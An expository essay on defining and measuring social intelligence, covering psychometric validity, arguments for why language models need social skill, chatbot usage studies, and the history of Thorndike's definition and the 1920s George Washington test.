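# Social intelligence as a goal for language technology: why it is wanted and how it has been defined

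## What social intelligence means and how a definition is tested

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and act well in dealings with them. Psychologists have tried to define and measure it since 1920, when Edward Thorndike distinguished it from skill with ideas and skill with machines. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to work with human language, took an interest much later. They want language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to be socially intelligent. Some of these researchers complain that AI still has no definition of social intelligence that is both precise and complete.

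Suppose a user planning a weekend away with friends tells a chatbot that their partner said "Fine. Do what you want." and asks whether to go. A system that takes the words literally will treat them as agreement and tell the user to have a good time, but most people would hesitate. A good reply depends on inferring what the partner meant, which may be close to the opposite of what they said. It also depends on the relationship and the setting, since the same words mean one thing after a week of arguments about money and another from someone who never minds and types tersely at work. The chatbot has only the user's account and no tone of voice, so it may have to ask for more information. Then it has to answer helpfully, perhaps by suggesting that the user find out what is bothering the partner before deciding. A system could understand the situation perfectly and still fail at this last step,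 for example by sending a long explanation of passive aggression to someone who has ten minutes to write back.

### Theory of mind and emotional intelligence

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, intend or feel. In the example, it covers the inference from "Fine" to "my partner is hurt". It is one part of social intelligence, because someone can make that inference correctly and then say something that makes the quarrel worse. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, write that perceiving feelings accurately is presumably necessary for a sensitive response but not sufficient. Lievens and Chan (2017), in *Practical Intelligence, Emotional Intelligence, and Social Intelligence*, describe a matching division in research on social intelligence between a cognitive side (decoding what other people say and do) and a behavioral side (being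 effective in social situations).

Emotional intelligence overlaps with social intelligence, and the boundary between them is partly a matter of taste. Mayer and Salovey (1993), in *The intelligence of emotional intelligence*, called it "a type of social intelligence" and described it as the ability to monitor one's own and others' emotions, tell them apart, and use the information to guide thought and action. Because this definition includes one's own emotions, it already covers more than dealings with others. Austin and Saklofske (2005), in *Far Too Many Intelligences?*, note that emotional intelligence includes managing one's own moods and stress, whereas social intelligence mainly concerns interpersonal skill and knowledge of social rules. A user who calms down before answering their partner is using emotional intelligence. Knowing that partners usually expect a say in weekend plans is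 social knowledge, which requires no sense of anyone's mood.

### From a construct to a measurement

Social intelligence is a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from behavior. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the term to language models. For example, people use a model's score on a mathematics benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to infer that the model has some mathematical ability.

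An operational definition defines an attribute by how it is measured, which avoids the inference. For example, a researcher can define hunger as the number of hours since an animal last ate. This is exact, but Cronbach and Meehl object that a theorist who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food will not accept it, because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent in the meantime. Defining social intelligence as the score on a hundred questions like the one about the trip, with an answer key, is also exact and open to the same objection. A person who scores 95 and alienates everyone at work is then socially intelligent by definition. Such a test also leaves out much of social life, because it consists only of written messages. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmarks for language models, uses the term content validity for whether a task covers all the important aspects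 of what it is meant to measure.

A researcher who rejects the shortcut needs other evidence that the scores reflect the construct. Much of it comes from comparing scores across tests.

### Correlation, shared variance and factor analysis

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A value of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation, 0 means no straight-line relation, and a negative value means that one set tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring *r* gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences in one set of scores that the other accounts for. A correlation of .50 therefore amounts to 25 percent shared variance, and one of .30 to 9 percent. In *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, Bryan and Mayer (2021) pooled 87 studies and found an average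 correlation of .23 between tests of social intelligence and tests of emotional intelligence, even after allowing for measurement error. That is about 5 percent shared variance, which is very little for two abilities whose definitions overlap so much.

When there are many tests, the pairwise correlations become hard to read, so researchers use factor analysis to look for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would account for the whole pattern. In the basic model, which Kearns writes as x = Lf + e, each observed score (x) is a weighted sum of the factors (f) plus error (e). The weights (L) are called loadings, and scores on a test with a high loading follow the factor closely. If two tests have only one factor in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Researchers name a factor, for example "verbal ability" or "social insight", by interpreting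 which tests load on it.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked two things of a new test. It should correlate with other tests of the same attribute (convergent validity), but not so highly with tests of a different attribute that it appears to measure that attribute instead (discriminant validity). Psychologists were used to discarding tests for correlations that were too low. Campbell and Fiske stressed that correlations can also be too high, and named social intelligence tests as the "classic case" of this problem.

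Social intelligence is usually contrasted with academic intelligence, the reasoning and verbal ability that IQ tests and school exams measure. In a hypothetical study, several hundred people take four tests: naming the emotion in photographs of faces, choosing the best reply to an awkward message, a vocabulary test, and completing number series. The correlations below are invented.

| | Faces (social) | Replies (social) | Vocabulary (academic) | Number series (academic) |
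|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (social) | – | | | |
| Replies (social) | .30 | – | | |
| Vocabulary (academic) | .50 | .48 | – | |
| Number series (academic) | .45 | .42 | .65 | – |

The academic tests do well here because they correlate at .65 with each other and at no more than .50 with any other test. The social tests do badly because each is more closely related to vocabulary than to the other social test. The faces and replies tests share 9 percent of their variance, while faces and vocabulary share 25 percent. A person's vocabulary score also predicts their replies score better than their faces score does.

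Factor analysis shows that a single factor can account for the correlations in the table. If the four tests have loadings of .59, .56, .85 and .76 on that factor, in the order of the table, the product of any two tests' loadings is within about .03 of their correlation. For the two social tests, the product is .33 and the correlation is .30, so the common factor leaves no agreement between them for a separate social factor to explain. The obvious reading is that both are mediocre tests of academic ability.

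Other readings are possible. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when an expected correlation fails to appear, we cannot tell from that figure alone whether the fault lies in the first test, the second test or the idea of the construct. The replies test may have a poor answer key, or recognizing faces and choosing replies may be separate abilities that should not share a name.

The form of a test also affects scores. Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of an attribute and a method, and two tests can correlate because they share either one. If the vocabulary and replies tests are both multiple-choice papers with long sentences, good readers will do well on both. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring at least two attributes, each by at least two methods, and checking whether scores for the same attribute still correlate when the method changes.

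Researchers can run the same checks on models instead of people. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that gave unusable rankings, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks correlated with each other about as strongly as they did among themselves. The study also found method effects. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format (regression weight .275) predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (.138).

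One of their cases, the social bias benchmark BBQ, comes close to social judgment. In a typical item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that one cannot tell. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest this is because a model may answer "John" from poor reasoning as well as from bias.

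Kearns also raises a problem with no real counterpart in human testing: language models differ enormously in size, and size predicts performance so strongly that a general factor drawn from benchmark scores may largely reflect size. A high correlation between a social benchmark and a mathematics benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the social one measures mathematics, nor is it evidence that the social benchmark measures anything social.

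### Correcting for unreliable tests

Low correlations sometimes have a duller cause, which is noise. The reliability of a test is the proportion of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences among the people taking it, as opposed to error. Two unreliable tests will correlate weakly even if they measure exactly the same thing. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

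r_true = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two tests. The correction matters a lot in this field because Bryan and Mayer found an average reliability of only .63 for tests of social intelligence, compared with .74 for emotional intelligence. If both social tests in the invented table have a reliability of .63, correcting their correlation raises it from .30 to .30 / √(.63 × .63) = .48.

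The correlation between the faces test and the vocabulary test has to be corrected too. If the vocabulary test has a reliability of .90, that correlation rises from .50 to .50 / √(.63 × .90) = .66, which is still higher than the corrected correlation of .48 between the two social tests. When the raw correlations are closer together, the correction can change the result. If faces and vocabulary had correlated at .35, the faces test would be more strongly correlated with vocabulary before correction (.35 against .30) but slightly more strongly correlated with the other social test after it (.48 against .46). Two researchers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether social intelligence is distinct because only one of them had made the correction.

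The correction formula can give impossible results when a test is very unreliable. Bryan and Mayer found social intelligence tests with reliabilities as low as .10. If one of those is paired with a test whose reliability is .63, the formula corrects an observed correlation of .30 to about 1.20, above the maximum possible value of 1.

### Three questions for a definition

Definitions of social intelligence can be compared first by what counts as success under each. For the user with the angry partner, success might mean that the system names the partner's feeling, that it picks the reply most people would approve of, or that the couple is on better terms by Sunday evening. A system could achieve any one of these without the others.

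Measuring social intelligence also requires someone to decide which answers are right. Austin and Saklofske describe two common solutions for tests of emotional intelligence, and the same difficulty applies to tests of social intelligence. Test makers can ask experts, though it is unclear who qualifies as an expert on situations such as a quarrel between lovers. Or they can use the most common answer in a large group, but then the answer key will probably be wrong for problems that only unusually perceptive people can solve.

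A measure of social intelligence must also capture something that other tests do not. If a vocabulary test would rank the same people in the same order, or a reasoning benchmark would do so for the same models, the scores are not evidence of a separate social ability, even if the definition sounds sensible.

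## Why language systems are said to need social intelligence

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Intelligence Data Infrastructure* that many researchers now argue social intelligence is a prerequisite of human-like AI, and they cite six works in support. One is a psychology handbook chapter by John Kihlstrom and Nancy Cantor about social intelligence in people. Thomas Erickson's 2009 paper is about designing digital systems that support their users' social intelligence. Two more, by Del Tredici and colleagues and by Radfar and colleagues, report experiments in which software classified social media posts better once it had information about who knew whom. Williams and colleagues argue that machines need a theory of mind to work in teams with people. Only Hovy and Yang (2021), in *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language*, say that NLP cannot reach human-level performance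 while it ignores the social side of language.

So there are several arguments here, with different premises, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

### Meaning depends on who is talking to whom

Hovy and Yang take the aim of NLP to be processing language as well as people do. People use language to get things done with one another, so anyone who has only the words misses much of what the speaker meant. In their view, NLP systems have only the words. They compare the field to economics before the 1970s, when economists assumed that everyone acts rationally on all the available information. That assumption made the models workable and was good enough for several purposes, but it left out much of how people decide.

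Hovy and Yang use the work of the philosopher Paul Grice to explain how listeners get from words to meaning. Grice held that people in conversation normally expect each other to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. When someone openly breaks one of these rules, the listener looks for another meaning. "Take your time, I love waiting for you" is so unlikely to be true that most people hear a complaint. A system that treats every speaker as following the rules will miss the complaint.

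Which reading is right depends on the situation. Hovy and Yang sort the relevant facts into seven factors, which overlap.

| Factor | An example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Machine translation that ignores age and gender can make a young German woman sound like an old American man |
| Receiver | A child who asks where the sun goes at night does not want Newton's celestial mechanics |
| Social relation | Close friends may trade slurs as a joke; from a stranger the same words are abuse |
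| Context | Denying that you smuggle animals sounds suspicious, unless someone has just asked |
| Social norms | Mourners expect a eulogy to say too much and to praise without evidence |
| Culture and ideology | North Americans say "please" even to close friends, which Arabic speakers may find awkward or rude |
| Communicative goal | Someone recruiting a partner for a project may exaggerate the payoff and skip the difficulties |

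Changing one factor, such as who is speaking, can change what a remark means. Suppose someone walks into a meeting ten minutes late and hears "Nice of you to join us." This is a reprimand if the manager says it, but a joke if it comes from a colleague of equal rank who arrived thirty seconds earlier. A solemn apology would be an odd reply to the joke.

Hovy and Yang also collect evidence that social information improves NLP systems. Radfar and colleagues improved hate-speech detection by up to 5 percent by including whether the people involved were friends. Del Tredici and colleagues modeled each user's social network and got better results on sentiment, stance and hate speech. Other researchers found that irony and sarcasm are easier to detect when the system has context beyond the sentence itself.

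Those experiments predate today's chatbots, and some of the failures that Hovy and Yang describe have shrunk without anyone adding social information by hand. They wrote in 2021 that conversational systems were bad at recognizing sarcasm. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on intended sarcasm three years later, it scored 67.3 on F1, a 100-point measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Crowd workers who took the same test averaged 64.8, and the best human score was 90.9. The low human average is fairly good evidence for the premise that meaning depends on context, because people often cannot tell from a short text alone whether a stranger was serious. It also makes matching the average person on isolated text a low standard, which a model trained mostly on words had already met.

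The weak step in the argument is from social information to social intelligence. A hate-speech filter with access to friendship data does better because friends are more likely to be joking, but it doesn't need to understand what friendship is. Hovy and Yang have shown that language systems need certain social information, but a system could have all of it and still give the user in the meeting bad advice.

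It is also unclear what the inputs are. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), a paper on how NLP researchers handle culture, warns that treating culture as social context "shifts the ambiguity from one term to the other", since someone then has to define social context. The warning is about culture, but it also applies to the seven factors, which include context but come with no rule for deciding which facts about a situation matter. A large part of the skill is knowing, for example, that who arrived when matters in the meeting and the color of the carpet does not.

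Inputs such as a speaker's age, ethnicity and friendships are also personal, and Hovy and Yang acknowledge that the data could leak or that people could be identified from supposedly anonymous records. A chatbot will often have to manage without this information or ask for it.

### People bring personal matters to chatbots

A more practical argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of language, is that people ask chatbots about their own lives, whether or not the chatbots were designed for it, and bad answers can hurt them. The strength of this argument depends partly on how often people do this. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, have both published estimates.

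Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used a language model to label messages from consumer accounts by topic, so that no researcher had to read them. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80 percent of use. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent, and games and role-play 0.4 percent, according to an article from United Nations University. OpenAI's summary of the same study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations and also classifies messages by purpose. It counts 11 percent as "Expressing", meaning that the user was neither asking for anything nor wanting a task done. These messages usually involve personal reflection, exploration or play, so the study's estimate of this kind of use is about 2 percent by topic but 11 percent by purpose.

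Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations. Its researchers excluded those in which people wanted stories, blog posts or other content, and found 131,484 conversations, or 2.9 percent, with an emotional or psychological motive, such as seeking advice about other people, coaching, counseling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent.

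A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported a share about twice as large, but it used a different definition. It counted any question about what the user should do in their own life, including what to do about a debt or an immigration application. Its researchers took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only unique users, which left about 639,000. About 38,000 of these, roughly 6 percent, asked for personal guidance. Health and careers accounted for more than half of the requests for guidance. Relationships accounted for 12 percent, or about 0.7 percent of all 639,000 conversations. Because the definitions differ, the two studies cannot show whether people had become more likely to confide in Claude.

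OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and still sorts them into asking, doing and expressing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other uses followed its earlier trend in the first quarter of 2026. Under that trend, messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of use by mid-2025. Most of those messages are still about ordinary things like recipes and homework.

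These small shares represent large numbers of messages and people. ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day at the time of the 2025 study, so 1.9 percent is about 47 million messages a day. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (Dataconomy, 2025). With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. OpenAI estimated that about the same proportion show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

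Averages also hide how unevenly people use chatbots. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues analyzed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. They also ran a 28-day trial with 981 people. In both datasets, very heavy use correlated with signs of emotional dependence. This could be because ChatGPT makes people dependent, because people already struggling use it more, or both. Whatever the cause, a product team looking only at the average message would miss the people for whom the quality of replies to emotional messages matters most.

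The published shares probably understate how often chatbots need social judgment. Requests for help with an email to a landlord, or a message turning down a wedding invitation, are probably counted as writing. In the 2025 Claude study, the researchers may have removed some of these requests at the start. Yet the user needs a message that the recipient will take in the right way, and writing one is a harder social task than many conversations about feelings.

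None of this settles how a chatbot should respond. People also tell their troubles to diaries and search engines, so the fact that they confide in a chatbot doesn't by itself show that it needs social intelligence. A company could have its chatbot decline personal questions, or answer the factual part and refer the user to someone qualified. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward help. OpenAI reports 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. This looks more like training in a particular procedure than like giving a system a general ability to deal with people.

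Declining well takes some social understanding, however. People in distress do not always say so, and users will soon ignore a system that refers everyone who mentions being tired to a crisis line. Referral also assumes that users can get help elsewhere, but Anthropic found users who said they were asking Claude because they could not get or afford a professional. The argument from use is a good reason to require a widely used chatbot to notice when a conversation has become personal and to avoid making things worse, but a much weaker reason to want one that is good company.

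### One cause behind many failures

Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Socially Aware Language Technologies* that a lack of "social awareness" is the common core of many problems in NLP, such as bias, weak evaluation and the risks of language models. Researchers usually treat these problems separately, each with its own remedy.

They divide social awareness into three parts, drawn as nested circles. Social factors are at the center and are much the same as the seven above. The next circle is interaction, meaning the exchanges between people and systems, including the norms, trust and power differences involved. Turn-taking is a simple case, in which a system has to know whether and when to respond. The outer circle is implication, the effect of a system on society, including stereotypes, misinformation and lost jobs.

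Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, may be the best evidence for a common cause. Hovy and Yang use it to illustrate social norms. Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like a 19-year-old American woman. Users fed it their racist and sexist opinions, and it soon began producing abuse of the same kind. Tay had no grasp of the norms it was breaking, it picked up the abuse from the people it was talking to, and the damage was public. The failure involved all three circles, so treating it as three separate problems would be artificial.

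Other failures are harder to attribute to a lack of social intelligence. Desai and colleagues suggested that wrong answers on the bias benchmark BBQ may come from poor reasoning as well as from bias. Poor evaluation is a fault in how researchers work, and a model's makers could keep testing it with multiple-choice questions even if it were very good with people. A chatbot that handled angry customers better would presumably add to job losses by replacing more of the staff who do that work now.

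Some risks would grow with social ability. Li and colleagues warn that more socially intelligent models may be better at producing persuasive misinformation and at psychological manipulation, and Yang and colleagues concede that bad actors could misuse socially aware systems. A lack of social awareness seems unlikely to cause harms that more of it would make worse.

The claim looks stronger than it is partly because "social awareness" refers sometimes to researchers and sometimes to software. Yang and colleagues first define socially aware language technologies as an approach researchers take, in which they study and build language systems starting from the systems' social side. In the same passage, they say that a socially aware system itself shows emotional intelligence, cultural competence and an ability to take other people's perspectives. If a failure counts as a lack of social awareness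 whenever either the model or its makers failed to account for something social, almost any failure that hurts people will count, and an engineer will learn little from the diagnosis about what to fix.

Social awareness would also leave part of the bias problem unsolved. Yang and colleagues point out that what benefits one group may harm another, and they say that social awareness does not require taking a moral stance. Even if a moderation system fully understood why one community finds a word affectionate and another finds it insulting, someone would still have to decide whether a post containing it stays up.

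If the problems really had a common cause, improving a model's grasp of, say, social relations should reduce several of the other problems at once, without separate work on each. This could be tested, but Yang and colleagues do not test it in their position paper. They conclude that socially aware language technology should be its own subfield, and it is enough for that conclusion that the problems are related and that the same people would be useful in solving them.

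### Social life and the origins of human intelligence

Other researchers argue from how humans became intelligent. Fan and colleagues, in *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2022), emphasize that social skills, more than skills with physical objects, separate people from their closest primate relatives. The best-known evidence is a 2007 experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better on problems that involved learning from others, communicating or reading intentions. On this view, if human intelligence grew out of an unusual talent for learning from and with other people, AI without that talent will lack something basic.

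*A Social Path to Human-Like Artificial Intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2023) makes a related argument about where AI will find new things to learn. A system that learns from existing data will eventually need data that nobody has produced yet. The paper argues that groups in nature keep generating novelty because individuals compete with and copy one another, and cultures build on what earlier generations found out. Some AI systems already learn this way. The programs that mastered the video game StarCraft II, for instance, improved by playing against other versions of themselves.

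According to Yang and colleagues, early AI researchers wanted machines that behaved like people, and assumed that this included social ability. As the field split into branches, researchers turned to problems of information and logic, where machines could make progress without social ability. Yang and colleagues see social awareness as one of the hard problems that remained unsolved.

Progress on the other side of that split has been very fast. By late 2026, AI systems had proved major open results in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nobody had to design these systems for social life first, which suggests that machines don't need social intelligence for high intellectual achievement.

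A defender of the prerequisite claim can reply that the systems do depend on social learning, because they learned from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for each other, including textbooks, arguments and explanations to beginners. This is a fair point about where their abilities came from. But it implies that a machine can benefit from people's social learning without taking part in social life, and the prerequisite claim was about what the machine itself must be able to do.

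Whether human-like AI needs social intelligence depends largely on what "human-like" means. If such an AI must get along with people, it needs social intelligence by definition, and no evidence from primates is necessary. If it only has to match people at difficult reasoning, AI's record in mathematics is strong evidence against the claim that it needs social intelligence. The argument of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues holds up better than the others because it is about how systems learn. But it supports letting many artificial agents learn from one another, and agents could become very good at StarCraft that way without learning anything about why someone would write "Fine. Do what you want."

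### Working in a team

Good teammates notice what others need before anyone asks. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* (Williams et al., 2022) argues that a machine working in a human team therefore needs a model of what its teammates know and intend, and should make its own behavior easy for them to predict. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded work on this through its Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams program. Researchers in the program had people carry out search-and-rescue missions in the video game Minecraft while software agents watched, inferred what each player believed, and tried to help. Businesses have taken up similar aims. For example, the start-up humans&, which announced its first funding in January 2026, set out to build AI that helps people work together.

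Suppose that in one of the rescue missions, a medic is heading for a room that a teammate has already cleared. A useful agent has to work out that the medic doesn't know this, and tell the medic when they can listen. This requires a narrow form of theory of mind and some sense of timing, but not charm. The team can judge the agent's help by whether they rescue more victims, which is a clearer standard of success than is available in most social situations.

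Teams can also get a lot of coordination from procedure. Hovy and Yang retell a story from the journalist Malcolm Gladwell about Korean Air, where co-pilots did not correct their captains' mistakes because doing so would have been disrespectful, and a series of crashes followed. In this account, the airline solved the problem by making English the working language of the cockpit, which removed the forms of speech that expressed the hierarchy. Co-pilots then needed less tact to speak up, so the airline did not have to make them more perceptive. Designers of human-machine teams can also change procedures, and a shared checklist may do more good than an agent that guesses at everyone's state of mind.

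The need is weaker still when software agents work only with each other. They can exchange instructions and results in a fixed format and correct each other bluntly without causing offense. They may still have to track what information another agent has, or whether it is bluffing in a negotiation, so some of what psychologists call social intelligence remains useful. Rules about greetings and saving face are unnecessary unless a person has to read the messages.

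### The case for keeping AI a tool

Some writers think the aim is a mistake. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), objects to thinking of AI systems as teammates or partners. He prefers "supertools", which greatly extend what people can do while leaving them in control and responsible for the results. He observes that designers have often tried to make machines more like people, but users have often preferred the plain version. Cash machines with buttons and a screen replaced early bank machines that had names such as Tillie the Teller. A person who treats a system as a colleague may also trust it too much, or blame it for decisions that its makers and operators should answer for.

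Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. He worries that if AI seems conscious, users may come to believe that it has feelings and deserves rights. He does not object to social skill as such, and wants AI companions to be helpful and even to have personalities, as long as they do not claim to suffer or to want things for themselves.

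Researchers who want socially intelligent AI share some of these worries. Li and colleagues mention the concern that skilled, human-like models will replace people and harm users' well-being. Yang and colleagues list over-reliance among the risks. Anthropic found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10 percent of supportive conversations, and it asks whether "endless empathy" could change what people expect from each other.

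The tool view is more convincing about how a system should present itself than about what it should be able to infer. Someone who wants help answering an angry partner needs a tool that can detect the partner's anger. A translation program doesn't need to act like a friend, but it should choose Korean politeness forms according to who is being addressed. Shneiderman's supertools could have a great deal of social understanding in this sense, with the user deciding what to do with it.

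The harder cases come when users treat the tool as a partner anyway. To explain one of their automatic classifiers, Phang and colleagues use a made-up exchange in which a user tells ChatGPT that it is their best friend, and it answers "Neat!" That reply avoids posing as a person, but a lonely user might find it crushing. A better reply, which would take more social skill than playing along, would be warm without claiming a friendship and might ask about the other people in the user's life.

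## Thorndike's definition of 1920 and the first test

In January 1920, *Harper's Magazine* published "Intelligence and Its Uses", an article for general readers by Edward Thorndike, a psychologist at Columbia University. During the First World War, psychologists had tested about 1.7 million American recruits, and Thorndike had served on the committee that helped the army sort men into jobs. Employers now wanted to do the same with clerks, salesmen and factory workers. But the army's main test for men who could read consisted of written problems, such as arithmetic, number series and pairs of words with the same or opposite meanings. It was unclear which civilian jobs such a test would be useful for.

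Thorndike thought that nobody is equally intelligent at everything, and he divided intelligence by what a person has to deal with. Mechanical intelligence is the ability to understand and manage physical things, such as a lathe, a boat or a piece of land. Abstract intelligence is the same ability with ideas and symbols, including words, numbers and scientific laws. Social intelligence is the ability to understand and manage people, both adults and children, and "to act wisely in human relations". Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, consider this definition broader than any that followed and note that most later researchers start from it.

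Thorndike wrote that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. He also thought that a successful politician would probably have done well as a salesman or a confidence man. The second example makes a stronger claim, because it implies that skill with people carries over from one social occupation to another. If good politicians were no better than anyone else at selling, there would be little reason to speak of one social intelligence instead of several separate skills.

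The phrase was older than Thorndike's definition. The philosopher John Dewey used it in *Moral Principles in Education* (1909), where he explained it as "the power of observing and comprehending social situations", and H. G. Lull used it in the title of a 1911 article on moral instruction. Both were writing about what schools should teach, not trying to rank people. Kihlstrom and Cantor's handbook chapter *Social Intelligence* (2000) credits Thorndike with coining the term, but a later version (2019) says, more accurately, that he popularized the concept. AI researchers also differ on the date. Li and colleagues cite "Thorndike (1921)", while *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a review of research on how AI models interpret human behavior, gives 1920, the year of the article that contains the definition.

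### Understanding, managing and acting wisely

Thorndike's definition combines understanding people, managing them and acting wisely toward them, but a person can have one of these abilities without another. For example, a foreman's best worker might be late three mornings in a row because he has been up all night with a sick child. Understanding the worker means realizing this, perhaps from a remark or from how tired he looks. Managing him means getting him to arrive on time, which the foreman could do by threatening to fire him, without understanding him at all. Acting wisely might mean moving him to the afternoon shift for a month. Another foreman might know all his workers' troubles and still be unable to get any of them to do what he asks.

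Thorndike used "understand and manage" for all three kinds of intelligence, so in this respect he treated people as one more kind of material. But a lathe has no interests, and its operator can judge the result by whether the part fits, whereas people have their own purposes, which may conflict with those of whoever is managing them. Thorndike added the words about acting wisely only for people, and they could mean either acting effectively or acting well toward others. A confidence man who talks a widow out of her savings shows a great deal of social intelligence in the first sense but very little in the second, however accurately he read her.

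The example of the confidence man suggests that Thorndike meant effectiveness. But he may not have seen a need to choose between effectiveness and good conduct, because toward the end of the article he argued that the able men who gain power are, on the whole, also somewhat more just and well-meaning. Anyone who doubts this has to decide which to measure. An employer can test salesmen for effectiveness by counting their sales, but to find out whether they acted well would have to ask the customers a year later whether they were glad they bought.

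Thorndike did not offer a test. He thought that anyone could see social intelligence at work in nurseries, barracks and factories, but that it "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory". To show it, people need someone to respond to, time to adjust their responses, and the use of face, voice and gesture. An ordinary test is fair because every candidate gets the same questions, such as the same number series. But an actor playing an angry customer will behave differently with a candidate who apologizes than with one who argues, so the two candidates soon face different tests. Researchers who test chatbots in live conversation have the same difficulty.

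### The George Washington test

A written test appeared within a few years anyway. Fred Moss, who had studied under Thorndike at Columbia, developed it at George Washington University with Thelma Hunt, his student and later his colleague. According to Feminist Voices' *Thelma Hunt*, a short biography, Moss had persuaded Hunt to give up chemistry for psychology. While still an undergraduate, she took a job at the US Civil Service Commission, where she helped develop mental tests. She and Moss later produced the first admission test for American medical schools, which gave them experience making examinations for large numbers of applicants.

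In 1927 they defined social intelligence as "the ability to get along with others". This is clearer than Thorndike's definition but much narrower, because it leaves out understanding and replaces wise action with harmony. The two often go together, but a nurse who makes an impatient surgeon stop and recount the sponges is acting wisely, even though they may get along less well afterwards. Someone who keeps the peace by agreeing with everybody would also count as highly socially intelligent under this definition.

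Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, reported on the test in October 1925. Moss had already tried it in several thousand cases where cities or agencies were selecting policemen, and had now given it to 1,200 George Washington University students. He hoped it would identify the "good mixers" who would get along in the world. The newspaper printed one question, about a Harvard graduate who works as the caretaker of a small playground. Students had to underline what he most likely was: a drunkard or drug addict, unusually fond of children, unable to adjust to a responsible position, or a "moron", then a technical term for someone with a mild intellectual disability.

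The Crimson did not give the answer, but it joked that Moss must have a low opinion of Harvard graduates, so the reporter evidently expected the correct choice to be one of the insults. The question seems to have little to do with getting along with people. A student could choose the expected answer by sharing the test maker's assumptions about Harvard and caretakers. A student who thought the man might like children, or who wanted to meet him before deciding, would probably lose the mark but might well be a better person to work with.

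The test spread quickly. In *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, published in Scientific American in August 1927, Moss and Hunt analyzed the scores of 7,000 people. Early editions of the test had a subtest on recognizing emotions from faces and another on social information. Moss and Hunt later dropped both and added one on humor. Weis and Süß describe the five subtests of the revised short form. The examples below are invented, except for the joke, which is an old one.

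| Subtest | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment in Social Situations | Find a solution to a social problem | A colleague presents your idea as her own. Do you correct her in the meeting, speak to her afterwards, complain to her manager, or stop sharing ideas? |
| Memory for Names and Faces | Study photographs, then recognize the same people in a larger group | Having studied twelve photographs, find Mr. Harold Pike among twenty-five |
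| Observation of Human Behavior | Mark statements about people true or false | "People sometimes laugh when they are embarrassed." |
| Recognition of the Mental States Behind Words | Choose which of four mental states a remark expresses | "Well, I suppose somebody has to do it." Is the speaker proud, resigned, terrified or curious? |
| Sense of Humor | Choose the best ending to a joke | The boss tells a clerk, "You should have been here at nine." The clerk replies, "Why, what happened?" |

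Some of these tasks are clearly relevant to dealing with people. Someone who can't tell resignation from pride will make mistakes at work, and forgetting a customer's name can lose a sale. But nobody taking the test has to speak to another person, adjust to a reply or control their own face and voice, all of which Thorndike considered essential. A police recruit could pick the best way to calm a drunk from a printed list and still shout at a drunk in person. Dropping the facial expression subtest also made the examination more dependent on reading, because only the memory subtest still used pictures of people.

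Weis and Süß object that scores depend less on socially intelligent behavior than on understanding what matters in certain social circles. In the humor subtest, for example, the best ending to a joke is the one that the test makers, or people like them, find funniest. An immigrant who makes friends easily might therefore do badly on it for years.

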